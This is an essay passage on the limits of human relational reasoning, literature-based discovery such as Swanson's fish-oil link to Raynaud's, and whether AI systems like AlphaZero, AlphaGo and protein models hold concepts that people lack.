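Halford tested the limit with Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They asked participants to interpret statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. Suppose that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. This is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. If the difference between the flavours also depends on whether the cakes have icing, the interaction is three-way. People can't easily divide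 such a problem into smaller ones, because no part of the interaction is enough to describe the whole.

The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with such data. In each problem, they saw a bar graph of invented results on an everyday topic and had to choose the wording that described it correctly. To separate the effect of complexity from that of quantity, the researchers compared one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that had the same total number of bars and about as many words. They likewise compared four-way interactions with pairs of three-way ones.

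Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Their confidence also fell, according to the University of Queensland (2005). The researchers concluded that people can handle a structure of about four variables at most.

The exact number depends on how one counts. A four-way interaction relates five things if the outcome is included, but the wording encouraged people to treat "prefers fresh to frozen" as a single thing, which brings the total back to four. A study of thirty people and one kind of graph would be weak evidence by itself, but the result is close to the limit found in memory experiments that used quite different methods. *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* (Halford, Cowan and Andrews, 2007) proposes that memory and reasoning share related limits.

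### What chunks and paper can do about the limit

Halford and colleagues explain how people could produce modern physics even though they can relate only four things at once. People can treat a relation between several things as a single quantity. Speed relates three things: speed itself, distance and time. But a driver who sees 60 km/h on a dial treats speed as one quantity and can then combine it with others. Acceleration relates two speeds and a time, and force relates a mass and an acceleration. A student can learn each concept in turn without having to relate more than four things at once.

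Chunking hides the relations inside the chunk. A driver can't tell from the number on the speedometer how speed would change if the distance grew and the time shrank. To work that out, the driver has to go back to speed, distance and time.

Forming a concept also takes practice with recurring patterns. In the 1970s William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed far more pieces correctly than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but the advantage nearly disappeared when the pieces were arranged at random. Masters therefore seem to rely on a large stock of familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, rather than a larger working memory. Like the concepts in the description-length example, chunks are useful only for patterns that come up often enough.

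Paper helps in another way, by storing partial results. Someone adding 79 and 86 on paper still has to see that 9 and 6 make 15. In the 2005 experiment, participants had the graph in front of them and still failed on five-way interactions, so a lack of storage can't have been the whole problem. They might have done better with a good procedure and unlimited time, which is why paper matters to the universality thesis.

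Only some relations can be broken into smaller pieces. Halford and colleagues test a relation by splitting it up and putting it back together. Suppose John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park and Mark played soccer at the park. These facts relate a player, a game and a place, but they can be replaced by two lists, one pairing players with games and the other pairing games with places. Combining the lists gives back exactly the three original facts.

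If we add a fourth fact, that Mark played soccer at the school, the second list must give both the park and the school for soccer. Combining the lists then produces the false claim that John played soccer at the school. Splitting the facts by player or by place also produces false claims, so a person has to consider player, game and place together.

One can get around this by giving each event a name, such as "JTS" for John's tennis at the school, and listing its parts. Halford and colleagues reply that whoever invents the names must first take in all three parts of each event, which is the difficult step.

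The same is true of some relations that are simple once known. Suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of five switches are up, and each switch moves at random. Someone who can watch only four of the switches will never find a pattern, because the fifth can always reverse the result. Yet anyone who hears the rule can apply it by counting. Halford and colleagues similarly argue that people who can't represent a task's structure can't devise a step-by-step method for it without help. A relation may therefore be too complex for people to discover and still be easy for them to learn. In the terms used earlier, it would be "not yet conceived" rather than "unlearnable".

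Not every relation has such a rule. The lamp might instead follow an arbitrary table that lists "on" or "off" for each combination of switches. With five switches, the table has 32 rows and takes 32 bits to store. With 20, it has 1,048,576 rows and takes over a million bits. If each correct prediction saves one bit, the learner with 1.5 million occasions would save slightly more bits than the table takes. With 30 switches, the table has over a billion rows and would take far more bits than even that learner could save.

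Even a machine with no limit on working memory therefore could not learn most relations among large numbers of variables. The concepts most likely to be available to it and not to people have more than four interacting parts but a fairly short description. Nobody knows how common these concepts are. Most of the laws that scientists have found can be broken into parts small enough for people to understand, but people can relate only four things at once, so they would find such laws first.

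### Whether machines can relate more

A language model can take in a whole book at once, but this mainly lets it hold more facts. It doesn't determine how many facts the model can relate in a single step. In most current language models, the basic operation compares tokens in pairs, and later layers combine the results. A relation among many facts may therefore take several steps to build, much as the concept of force builds on acceleration, and acceleration on speed.

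Depending on a network's design, more hardware might do little to increase the complexity of the relations it can represent. In one kind of network that Halford and colleagues describe, a relation with *k* terms needs *n*^(*k*+1) units, where *n* is the number of units that represent each term. With *n* = 10, a four-term relation takes 100,000 units and a five-term relation takes a million, so a network a thousand times larger could manage only three more terms. The cognitive scientist Tony Plate devised a method that uses the same number of units however many terms there are, although what the network recalls is noisy and a separate memory has to clean it up.

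Perception may offer a way around the four-variable limit. Halford and colleagues apply it only to deliberate thought, since vision handles far more information at once. But vision works only on input from the eyes, and people can't reprogram it to see patterns in tax records or genomes. Neural networks can learn from almost any kind of data in a similar way. An image classifier already combines thousands of pixel values in one judgment, so in that sense machines passed four variables long ago, as human vision did before them. Yudkowsky's proposed sense for code would work in the same way.

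It is harder to establish whether a model can do this with unfamiliar facts it has just read. Problems with many linked facts can be misleading tests. Suppose a model reads 50 statements of the form "Ann is taller than Bob" and has to say who is tallest. By Halford's analysis, each inference relates only three things, two premises and a conclusion, so a patient person with a pencil could also solve the problem. Success shows that the model is accurate over many steps, which is valuable, but doesn't show that it can relate more things in a single step.

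The 2005 experiment suggests a better test. Researchers could give a model invented data in which five, six or seven variables interact, and prevent it from writing out intermediate steps. The variables would need to be unfamiliar so that the model couldn't rely on chunks learned in training. The test would also need many different problems, since a model could get a few right by using cues in the wording. If the model's accuracy stayed well above chance at six variables, it would be relating more variables at once than the people in Halford's experiment could.

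## Connections between distant fields

Some discoveries require people to relate only two or three facts, well within the limit that Halford proposed. Even so, decades can pass before anyone makes them if no single person knows all the facts.

Suppose human knowledge consists of 1,000 topics and each specialist knows five. Then 200 specialists could cover every topic without overlap. But each could compare only the ten pairs among their own five topics, so together they could compare 2,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs, or 0.4 per cent. They could also compare only 2,000 of the roughly 166 million possible sets of three. A single mind that knew all 1,000 topics could compare every pair and every set of three, even if it knew no more facts than the 200 specialists together.

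More specialists would help if they combined topics in new ways. Covering every pair of topics would take at least 49,950 people who each know five, and covering every triple would take over 16 million. The world may have that many researchers, but they aren't spread evenly across the combinations. A heart specialist is likely to learn about blood vessels but very unlikely to learn about ceramics.

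### Why specialists become narrower

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argues that people have been losing breadth because each new researcher must first learn what earlier researchers discovered, which takes longer as knowledge grows. Researchers can respond by studying for longer or by learning a smaller part of their field.

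Jones looked for both responses in United States patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. The age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Among solo inventors, the chance of changing technological field between one patent and the next fell by about 6 per cent per decade. The age figures are less reliable than the others, because Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and that quarter was not a random sample.

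Jones also compared fields by how much knowledge lay behind their patents, which he measured by counting the patents each one cited, the patents that those cited, and so on. Inventors with more knowledge behind their patents worked in larger teams and changed field less often, but they started at almost the same age as other inventors. His explanation is that few people will enter a field that demands many extra years of study for the same income, so those who enter it learn a smaller share of it instead.

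This may partly explain the fall in advances per scientist mentioned earlier. Teams can make up for some of the lost breadth. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor, which began as Ted Hoff's idea. Hoff and his colleague Stan Mazor didn't know how to turn the design into a working chip, but Federico Faggin did. That team succeeded partly because Hoff and Mazor knew what they were missing. Teams help less with connections that nobody suspects, because the specialists have no reason to contact each other.

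### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, found a connection of this kind in medicine. People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks in which the blood supply to their fingers or toes shuts down, usually in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a search tool for biomedical research, describes how Swanson found a few reports that these patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red cells. He then searched for articles on those properties of blood that did not mention Raynaud's. Some reported that fish oil in the diet made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Together, the two sets of articles suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

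There were about 2,000 articles on Raynaud's and 1,000 on fish oil, but the two groups of researchers seem to have had no contact. Swanson called such a finding "undiscovered public knowledge", because every part of it was already in print.

Information scientists have since turned his reasoning into the A-B-C procedure. A researcher who has a problem but no idea where the answer will come from can proceed as follows:

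1. Collect articles on the problem, A (Raynaud's), and list the things they connect with it, B (thick blood, stiff red cells).
2. Collect articles on each B, and list the things they connect with it, C (fish oil, among many others).
3. Discard every C that already appears together with A in some article.
4. Rank what remains, and ask an expert to examine the best candidates.

This is the open form of the procedure. In the closed form, the researcher already suspects a connection between A and C and looks only for the Bs they share. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes Arrowsmith, a program by Swanson and Neil Smalheiser that automates part of this procedure. Two medical articles share many words because both are medical, so the program ignores several thousand common words selected by hand. Users can also restrict the results to a category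 such as dietary factors.

The reasoning can't prove that a treatment works. Pneumonia raises the body's temperature and a cold bath lowers it, but a cold bath doesn't cure pneumonia. Likewise, thick blood might have been a side effect of Raynaud's or of whatever caused Raynaud's.

*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989) reports a trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. After six weeks, the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31 minutes to 46 in the fish-oil group. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs without another disease, benefited. Among these patients, cold no longer caused an attack at a later visit in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil.

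In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson presented the 1989 trial of fish oil for Raynaud's as support for his method. Few others followed it up. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (2004), Wren searched for papers on both fish oil and Raynaud's and found five. Three were about searching text, one was the 1989 trial, and one found no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's came with another disease. University of Michigan Health's *Raynaud's Disease (Holistic)* gives the evidence for fish oil two stars out of three and describes a single trial. The method's best-known success therefore depends largely on 20 people with primary Raynaud's.

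### Too many links to follow

Wren's main concern was that the procedure finds far too many connections. He used a computer to check which of 112,805 genes, drugs, diseases and other items appeared together in 12.9 million records from MEDLINE, a database of medical literature. He found 10.9 million direct links, less than 0.2 per cent of the possible pairs. But a few items, such as "blood", appear with almost everything, so almost any two items are linked indirectly. The mere existence of an indirect link is therefore very weak evidence of anything.

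To rank the indirect links, Wren first scored each direct one by how much more often its two items appear together than chance would predict:

score(A, B) = *P*(A and B) / [*P*(A) × *P*(B)]

Suppose two terms each appear in 10 per cent of abstracts. By chance, they would appear together in 1 per cent, so if they appear together in 4 per cent, their link scores 4. Wren scored an indirect link, from A to B to C, by its weaker step. If the steps score 4 and 1.5, the indirect link scores 1.5. He then averaged these scores over all the Bs that A and C share.

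When tested on known links, this method ranked the informative ones much higher than a simple count of shared Bs did. But it placed fish oil 1,512th on the list for Raynaud's, compared with 1,025th by simple counting. Magnesium, which Swanson had connected with migraine in 1988, came 458th on the migraine list. The lists included links that doctors already knew, but someone starting at the top would still have had to go through hundreds of entries to reach either of Swanson's ideas.

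### Hypotheses that experts would miss

Another way to choose is to look for plausible connections that researchers are unlikely to find by themselves. Sourati and Evans (2021) do this in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* by including researchers in the network, where each paper connects its authors with the materials and properties it mentions.

A program can estimate which ideas are within experts' reach by taking random walks through a network of papers, authors, materials and properties. A walk might start at "thermoelectric", the property of turning heat into electricity. The program picks a random paper that mentions this property, then a random author or material from that paper, then another paper with the same author or material, and so on. The walk often reaches materials that thermoelectricity researchers or their co-authors have worked on.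 It rarely crosses between two fields that share no researchers.

Sourati and Evans first used the walks to predict discoveries. They chose a starting year, used only earlier papers, and picked the 50 materials most likely to turn out to have a given property. Across three properties and 17 starting years, the predictions were on average about twice as precise as those of a model that used only the papers' text. They used the same method to predict which existing drugs would enter trials against COVID-19. Between 36 and 38 per cent of the drugs they picked entered trials within a year, compared with 10 per cent for the text-only model.

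These results show that the method could predict which drugs researchers would test next. They are weaker evidence that the drugs work, because a drug counted as a success once a trial of it was registered, whatever the trial found.

Sourati and Evans then reversed it to find "alien" hypotheses, which experts are unlikely to think of. In effect, their program ranks materials by

score = *β* × (distance from experts) + (1 − *β*) × (plausibility)

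where *β* runs from 0 to 1. Distance is the number of steps between the material and the property in the network, and plausibility comes from how similarly the literature uses their names. The program puts both on a common scale with an average of 0. Suppose a familiar material scores −1 for distance and 1.2 for plausibility, while a remote one scores 1.5 and 0.8. At *β* = 0, the familiar material wins by 1.2 to 0.8. At *β* = 0.3, the remote one wins by 1.01 to 0.54.

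Sourati and Evans checked the suggestions against physical simulations that the program had not seen. The simulations estimate a material's power factor, which indicates how good a thermoelectric it is likely to be. The higher *β* was, the less likely researchers were to study the suggested materials in the following 18 years, but the power factors stayed high until *β* was close to 1. Some promising materials had no path to thermoelectricity in the network. This is good evidence that researchers overlook plausible candidates, but it is not a discovery of new thermoelectrics. Simulated values existed for only 30 per cent of the unstudied materials, and the check did not involve making and measuring any of the materials.

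The hypotheses are also less alien than the name suggests. Every material and property in them already has a name, and a chemist could understand any of them at once. In the terms used earlier, the answers are "unknown so far", and understanding them requires no new concepts.

Sourati and Evans suggest that similar programs could look for ideas that human minds handle badly, such as treatments that combine many drugs. Someone who can relate only four things at once would struggle to see how five drugs interact. But 4,000 drugs can be combined into about 8.5 quadrillion sets of five, so a machine would also need a good way to choose among them.

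### What language models have connected

Language models have learned from far more fields than any specialist, so one might expect them to find many such connections. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asks why models that have memorised almost all human knowledge haven't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thinks that even a moderately intelligent person who knew so much would notice when two findings pointed to a cure. The blogger who shared the question had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked them, though by 2025 he was less sure.

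No person has ever known that much, so Patel's comparison is hard to test. People do often miss connections between things they know. Breeders selected animals for centuries before Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace realised that nature could do something similar.

One explanation is that models usually think about a subject only when someone asks. In *AI Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern proposes that models should also search for connections in the background. This would be expensive, so Gwern suggests using such models mainly to produce training data for cheaper ones. Understanding AI's *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* argues that models are also limited because they usually stop learning when their training ends, whereas people form new connections and hunches all day as they learn.

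Even if both limitations were removed, a machine would still have to choose which pairs to pursue. A person working day and night would need almost a year to spend a minute on each of the 499,500 pairs, and many copies of the machine could finish much sooner. But suppose that only 50 of the pairs are valuable, and that the machine recognises 90 per cent of those and wrongly approves 1 per cent of the rest. It would approve 45 valuable pairs and about 4,995 worthless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its suggestions would be valuable. For half of its suggestions to be valuable, it could approve only about one in 11,000 of the worthless pairs.

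Mathematicians can quickly discard bad suggestions when a computer can check the proofs, but doctors may need to run a trial for each one. Even if models are equally good at proposing connections in both fields, they should therefore produce confirmed results sooner in mathematics than in medicine.

Models reported to have solved open problems have sometimes only found existing solutions in the literature. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, which was useful but required no new connection between results.

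Another case from 2025 is closer to Swanson's. José Penadés of Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system for generating hypotheses, how certain virus-like pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. His group had worked out the answer but had not yet published it. The system's leading suggestion, that the pieces use tails from different viruses, matched the group's result. Penadés later said that the parts of the answer had already appeared in separate publications and that the system had put them together.

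The claim that models never make useful connections was therefore already doubtful in 2025, and the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 make it harder still to defend. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has a more demanding objection. According to Slashdot, he thinks that AI only fills in blanks between existing facts, and that a breakthrough requires a system to question its training data and ask unexpected questions. By that standard, Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis would not count as a breakthrough either. Patel's standard is lower, and the co-scientist's answer comes close to meeting it.

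### When a link becomes a concept

The fish-oil hypothesis connects things that already had names, and it applies only to them. A link becomes a new concept when it helps people sort or predict cases beyond the ones it first joined. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* gives the example of Newton, who explained falling apples and orbiting moons within one framework. Saying only that apples and moons were alike in some way would have been a link. Universal gravitation was a concept because it also applied to tides and comets, and astronomers later used it to predict where to find Neptune.

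We can use the description-length principle to estimate roughly when such a concept becomes worthwhile. Linking each of ten phenomena to all the others takes 45 links, but linking each of them to one shared concept takes only ten. For three phenomena, both methods take three links. A shared concept therefore starts to save links with the fourth phenomenon, though it may take several more before the savings outweigh the added length of the concept's definition.

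Swanson did form a new concept, undiscovered public knowledge, but it was about published research rather than blood. By his own account, he found the fish-oil connection by accident. Once he had the concept, he could look for other pairs of literatures that together implied something found in neither, and this led him to the connection between magnesium and migraine.

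## Machine knowledge that human experts lacked

Swanson found his connections in articles that people had written, whereas AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, so it must have reached independently any idea it shares with human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes a study of the trained network using probes, which are small models trained to detect a concept in a network's representations. The probes recovered many human chess concepts.

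Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and the best human players lacked. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaZero. A journal published a revised version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

### Concept vectors from rejected moves

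AlphaZero chooses its moves with a network and a search. The network takes in a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates the likely result. The search uses those numbers to explore sequences of moves and replies, and ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that the preferred line often contains more of some concept, such as active pieces, than the rejected ones, and that this concept corresponds to a direction in the network's representations, called a concept vector.

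Suppose the network described each position with only three numbers. A position from the preferred line might be (0.6, 0.2, 0.9) and one from a rejected line (0.1, 0.8, 0.9). To score a position, we multiply its numbers by those of a candidate vector and add up the results. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives the preferred position 0.6 and the rejected one 0.1, so it tells them apart. The real calculation looks for a non-zero vector *v* that has the smallest possible sum of absolute values and satisfies

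*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

where *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the network's numbers *t* moves into the preferred and the rejected line. Keeping the sum small favours vectors with few non-zero entries, which leaves out irrelevant information. If the plan is to avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality runs the other way.

The method works on concepts that people already have. For puzzles on standard strategic themes, the conditions held in 90 to 92 per cent of test cases the researchers had kept back. When they nudged the network's numbers along the vector for one theme, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, which suggests that it uses the concept to choose moves. The method would miss any concept that doesn't lie along a single direction.

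Schut and colleagues looked for advanced concepts in positions where the finished program and an earlier version disagreed about the best move. The earlier version was 75 rating points weaker, so the finished program should score about 61 per cent against it. These positions gave them many vectors, but some represented familiar ideas and others applied to only one position.

### Filters for teachable and new concepts

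The researchers next tested whether another network could learn each concept from examples. They collected positions that fitted the concept's vector, then looked for a student among earlier versions of AlphaZero from its training. The student had to agree with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of those positions, so that it had something to learn. Schut and colleagues report that this stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

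They trained each student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students improved much more with these positions than with random ones from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of them produced gains that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

To test whether AlphaZero's concepts were new to people as well as teachable, the researchers compared its games with those of grandmasters. They fed 17,184 positions from each into the network and counted the independent ways in which its numbers varied, called the rank. If a network used three numbers and the third was always the sum of the other two, the rank would be 2. At layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. The positions themselves had almost the same rank, 728 and 730, so AlphaZero's games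 were not simply more varied on the board.

This difference of about 5 per cent is only weak evidence of new concepts. AlphaZero's network produced the numbers for both sets. Because the network was trained on AlphaZero's own games, it may distinguish more finely between positions of the kinds common in those games. An extra direction could also be noise.

The novelty filter applies the same idea to single concepts. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's vector from a fixed number of directions typical of human games, then from the same number typical of AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the closer match at every number they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Of every 10,000 original candidates, 240 would pass the teachability filter and about 175 would pass both.

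The novelty filter can detect only which ideas are missing from grandmasters' games, and grandmasters may know some of those ideas. An idea that every grandmaster understands but rarely has the chance to play could pass the filter.

### What four grandmasters learned

Four leading players, Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, agreed to be taught. Each spent two hours on puzzles from three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept, then an hour studying AlphaZero's solutions and two more hours on new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers taught by example because a wholly new concept might have needed a new word. They didn't tell the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

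| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

The numbering hides which player got which score. Together they went from 13 puzzles out of 52 to 24. The last player's gain of 6 percentage points amounts to a single puzzle. (The journal version prints that player's final score as 7 out of 15, but the 44 per cent in the preprint fits 7 out of 16.)

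Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. It gives the standard error, the usual measure of how far chance might have shifted an average, as 0.12, which looks too small. By the ordinary formula, eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that, so luck alone probably doesn't explain it.

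In one puzzle, White is about to make the ninth move. The grandmaster brought a bishop out to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the same bishop further forward, where Black could chase it off by advancing a pawn one square. The bishop then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference is that Black's pawn has moved, which leaves Black's king less secure. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six, and then goes on bringing out other pieces. White stands better in that line, but would be lost if the pawn were still on its original square.

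Human players often provoke a weakness like this, and they sometimes sacrifice a queen, though usually for an immediate gain. Schut and colleagues think the novelty was combining the two, with a queen sacrifice whose benefit comes slowly. They admit it isn't clear what this puzzle has in common with others from the same concept. Even so, the grandmaster who studied these puzzles improved from solving none out of four to solving two out of four new ones. Schut and colleagues suspect that people rely too much on rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, while AlphaZero puts less weight on the value of pieces and more on space and activity.

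The experiment's main weakness is that it had no control group. All four players studied the concepts, so nobody knows how much they would have gained from an hour studying AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The tests on student networks did include that comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves, though they think players at this level do so anyway.

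The study counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move and, as far as the player's notes showed, the player had chosen it for the right reasons. This standard was strict about reasoning, but it could also penalise good chess. In one position, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster objected that other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent the chance to make a mistake. AlphaZero doesn't take this into account because it plays as if its opponent were as strong as itself. Some players may therefore have improved partly at predicting AlphaZero rather than at playing chess, and the study didn't test whether they went on to win more games.

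With those reservations, the result supports the "not yet conceived" sense of "beyond us". Some of the best players in the world seem to have lacked something they could pick up from a few examples. A sceptic could say that they already had every concept involved and learned only when to apply it, so what they learned was "unknown so far". The two senses are hard to separate here, because knowing when a concept applies is a large part of having it.

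A few of the puzzles are closer to "unlearnable in practice". In one, AlphaZero kept the queens on the board while Black prepared an attack, having calculated a tactical reply. The grandmaster called the reply very nice but hard to spot. A person could understand each step of such a plan and still be unable to calculate far enough ahead to trust it during a game.

None of this is evidence about whether some concepts are unlearnable for humans in principle. One grandmaster failed to learn a concept about playing for space with fewer pieces. But the hour of study covered three or four concepts, with only four puzzles for each, so the failure could reflect either a badly chosen example or a limit of the human mind.

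### Human concepts that fade in later layers

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse question of where human concepts disappear inside a chess program. The program is a network of the same general type as current language models, with 270 million parameters and 18 layers. It plays at grandmaster level without any search.

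They trained probes at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 to separate positions that illustrate a strategic concept from positions that don't. They tested six concepts, including the knight outpost, a square deep in the opponent's half where a pawn protects the knight. Guessing would be right half the time. In the early layers, the better probes were right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time for the clearest concepts. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent.

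Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the layers most responsible for good play have drifted towards "alien" representations, but these late layers may simply contain less information of every kind. Someone adding up a restaurant bill needs the price of each dish at first and only the total at the end, so the absence of prices from their final notes wouldn't show that they had calculated in an alien way. Similarly, the last layers of this network have to produce a verdict on a move, and by then an earlier layer may already have taken the knight's outpost into account.

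The study did not test this explanation. Two of its three methods used only the numbers attached to the candidate move, so they would have missed a concept that the network stored elsewhere. The third method used everything in the layer, and its accuracy also fell, but it was the least accurate method throughout.

The AlphaZero results only partly support the alternative explanation. Schut and colleagues needed more examples to find a vector for a chess piece in the part of the network that estimates the result. They suggested that the network may no longer need to represent a specific piece when its estimate is a single number. However, they could still find strategic themes in AlphaZero's late layers, with the 90 to 92 per cent success mentioned above. The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because their test used whole lines of play in a different kind of network, but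 human concepts evidently don't fade in every strong chess program.

A better test would remove a human concept, such as the knight outpost, from the early layers and see whether the network still chose the same moves. If it played worse in positions with knight outposts, it probably uses the concept in those layers before computing something else in later ones. If its moves stayed the same, it must be choosing them in some other way.

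Lomasov and colleagues also tested the concepts on Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, making memorised openings useless. Experts chose and labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. One type of probe recognised knight outposts with 83.6 per cent accuracy in ordinary positions and 72.4 per cent in Chess960. The researchers take such drops as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns and has no general grasp of the principles. This fits the network's play, which falls to nearly amateur level in Chess960. But the probe was also trained only on ordinary positions, which may explain some of the drop.

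Training the probes on Chess960 alone often made them even less accurate. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that these positions are harder for the network to interpret. A simpler explanation may be that 40 examples of each concept are too few to train a probe with 1,024 inputs.

These results don't support any of the four senses. Failing to find six human concepts in the late layers doesn't show whether those layers contain different concepts or just the remains of a finished calculation.

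### Go after move 37

The best-known example of a machine surprising an expert comes from Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators and Lee. Schut and colleagues use this move as their main illustration of knowledge that only a machine had. Lee later said that AlphaGo's play had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right.

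By itself, Move 37 was an answer to a question Lee could have asked, which was where to play next, so it belongs under "unknown so far". It would become a concept only when players could recognise other positions where the same idea applied.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied how professional play changed afterwards. They analysed 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of each professional game in a dataset covering 1950 to 2021. They scored each move using KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person. If KataGo gave its own choice a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's move 49 per cent, the move scored 100 − (52 − 49) = 97.

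Shin and colleagues rated a game as more novel the earlier it departed from all previous games in the records. If the first nine moves had been played in that order before but the tenth had never followed them, the game became new at move 10.

The quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Games also began to depart from known sequences sooner, even though the growing stock of past games should make that harder.

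The new moves also got better. Before 2016, moves that began a new line of play were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which almost closed the gap.

Players might simply have memorised the programs' favourite moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

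- About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's choice. When they removed those, the remaining moves still showed the improvement.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had become new, so players could hardly have memorised the whole position. Quality rose between moves 21 and 50 as well.
- Players also improved in their replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line.
- Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, dated just before AlphaGo's victory. If players had been copying such games, their moves would no longer have counted as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

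These checks make pure memorisation unlikely, but players could still have memorised moves for part of the board. Go players learn standard sequences for the corners, and the same corner sequence can appear in games that differ everywhere else. A player could have copied one from a program and used it in a game that these checks classify as new.

The study also has no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether the greater novelty caused the better play. But the timing is hard to explain without the programs, and the evidence covers a whole profession, whereas the chess experiment had four players. The evidence suggests that people can learn from a superhuman machine and then apply what they learned where the machine has given them no answer. The players may have learned a set of reusable ideas that were "not yet conceived" before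 2016, or they may mainly have revised their estimates of moves they already understood, in which case the new knowledge was only "unknown so far". Move records can't show which happened, because they don't include the players' reasons.

### Protein features without a name

Biology has no equivalent of KataGo that can judge each answer, although models of proteins may contain far more that people don't know.

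Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, looked inside ESM-2, a model that learned from the amino-acid sequences of natural proteins. They used a small version with six layers and 320 units in each. A single unit is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated things. To separate them, Simon and Zou trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's numbers *x* as

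*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction in the model's representations, and each *f* is the strength of that direction at one point in a protein. Most strengths are zero at any given point, so a few directions make up the representation there. Simon and Zou call these directions "features" and found 10,420 of them for each layer.

The researchers compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists describe the parts of proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 features closely matched a known concept, and a layer's features covered up to 143 concepts. Among the model's original units, at most 46 in any layer matched a concept, and they covered at most 15 concepts. The matches disappeared when the researchers shuffled the model's weights, so the matches reflect what the model learned from proteins.

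Across the layers, however, Swiss-Prot supplied a label for fewer than 20 per cent of the features, leaving more than 8,000 unlabelled in a typical layer. Many of these probably describe things that biologists already know rather than new discoveries.

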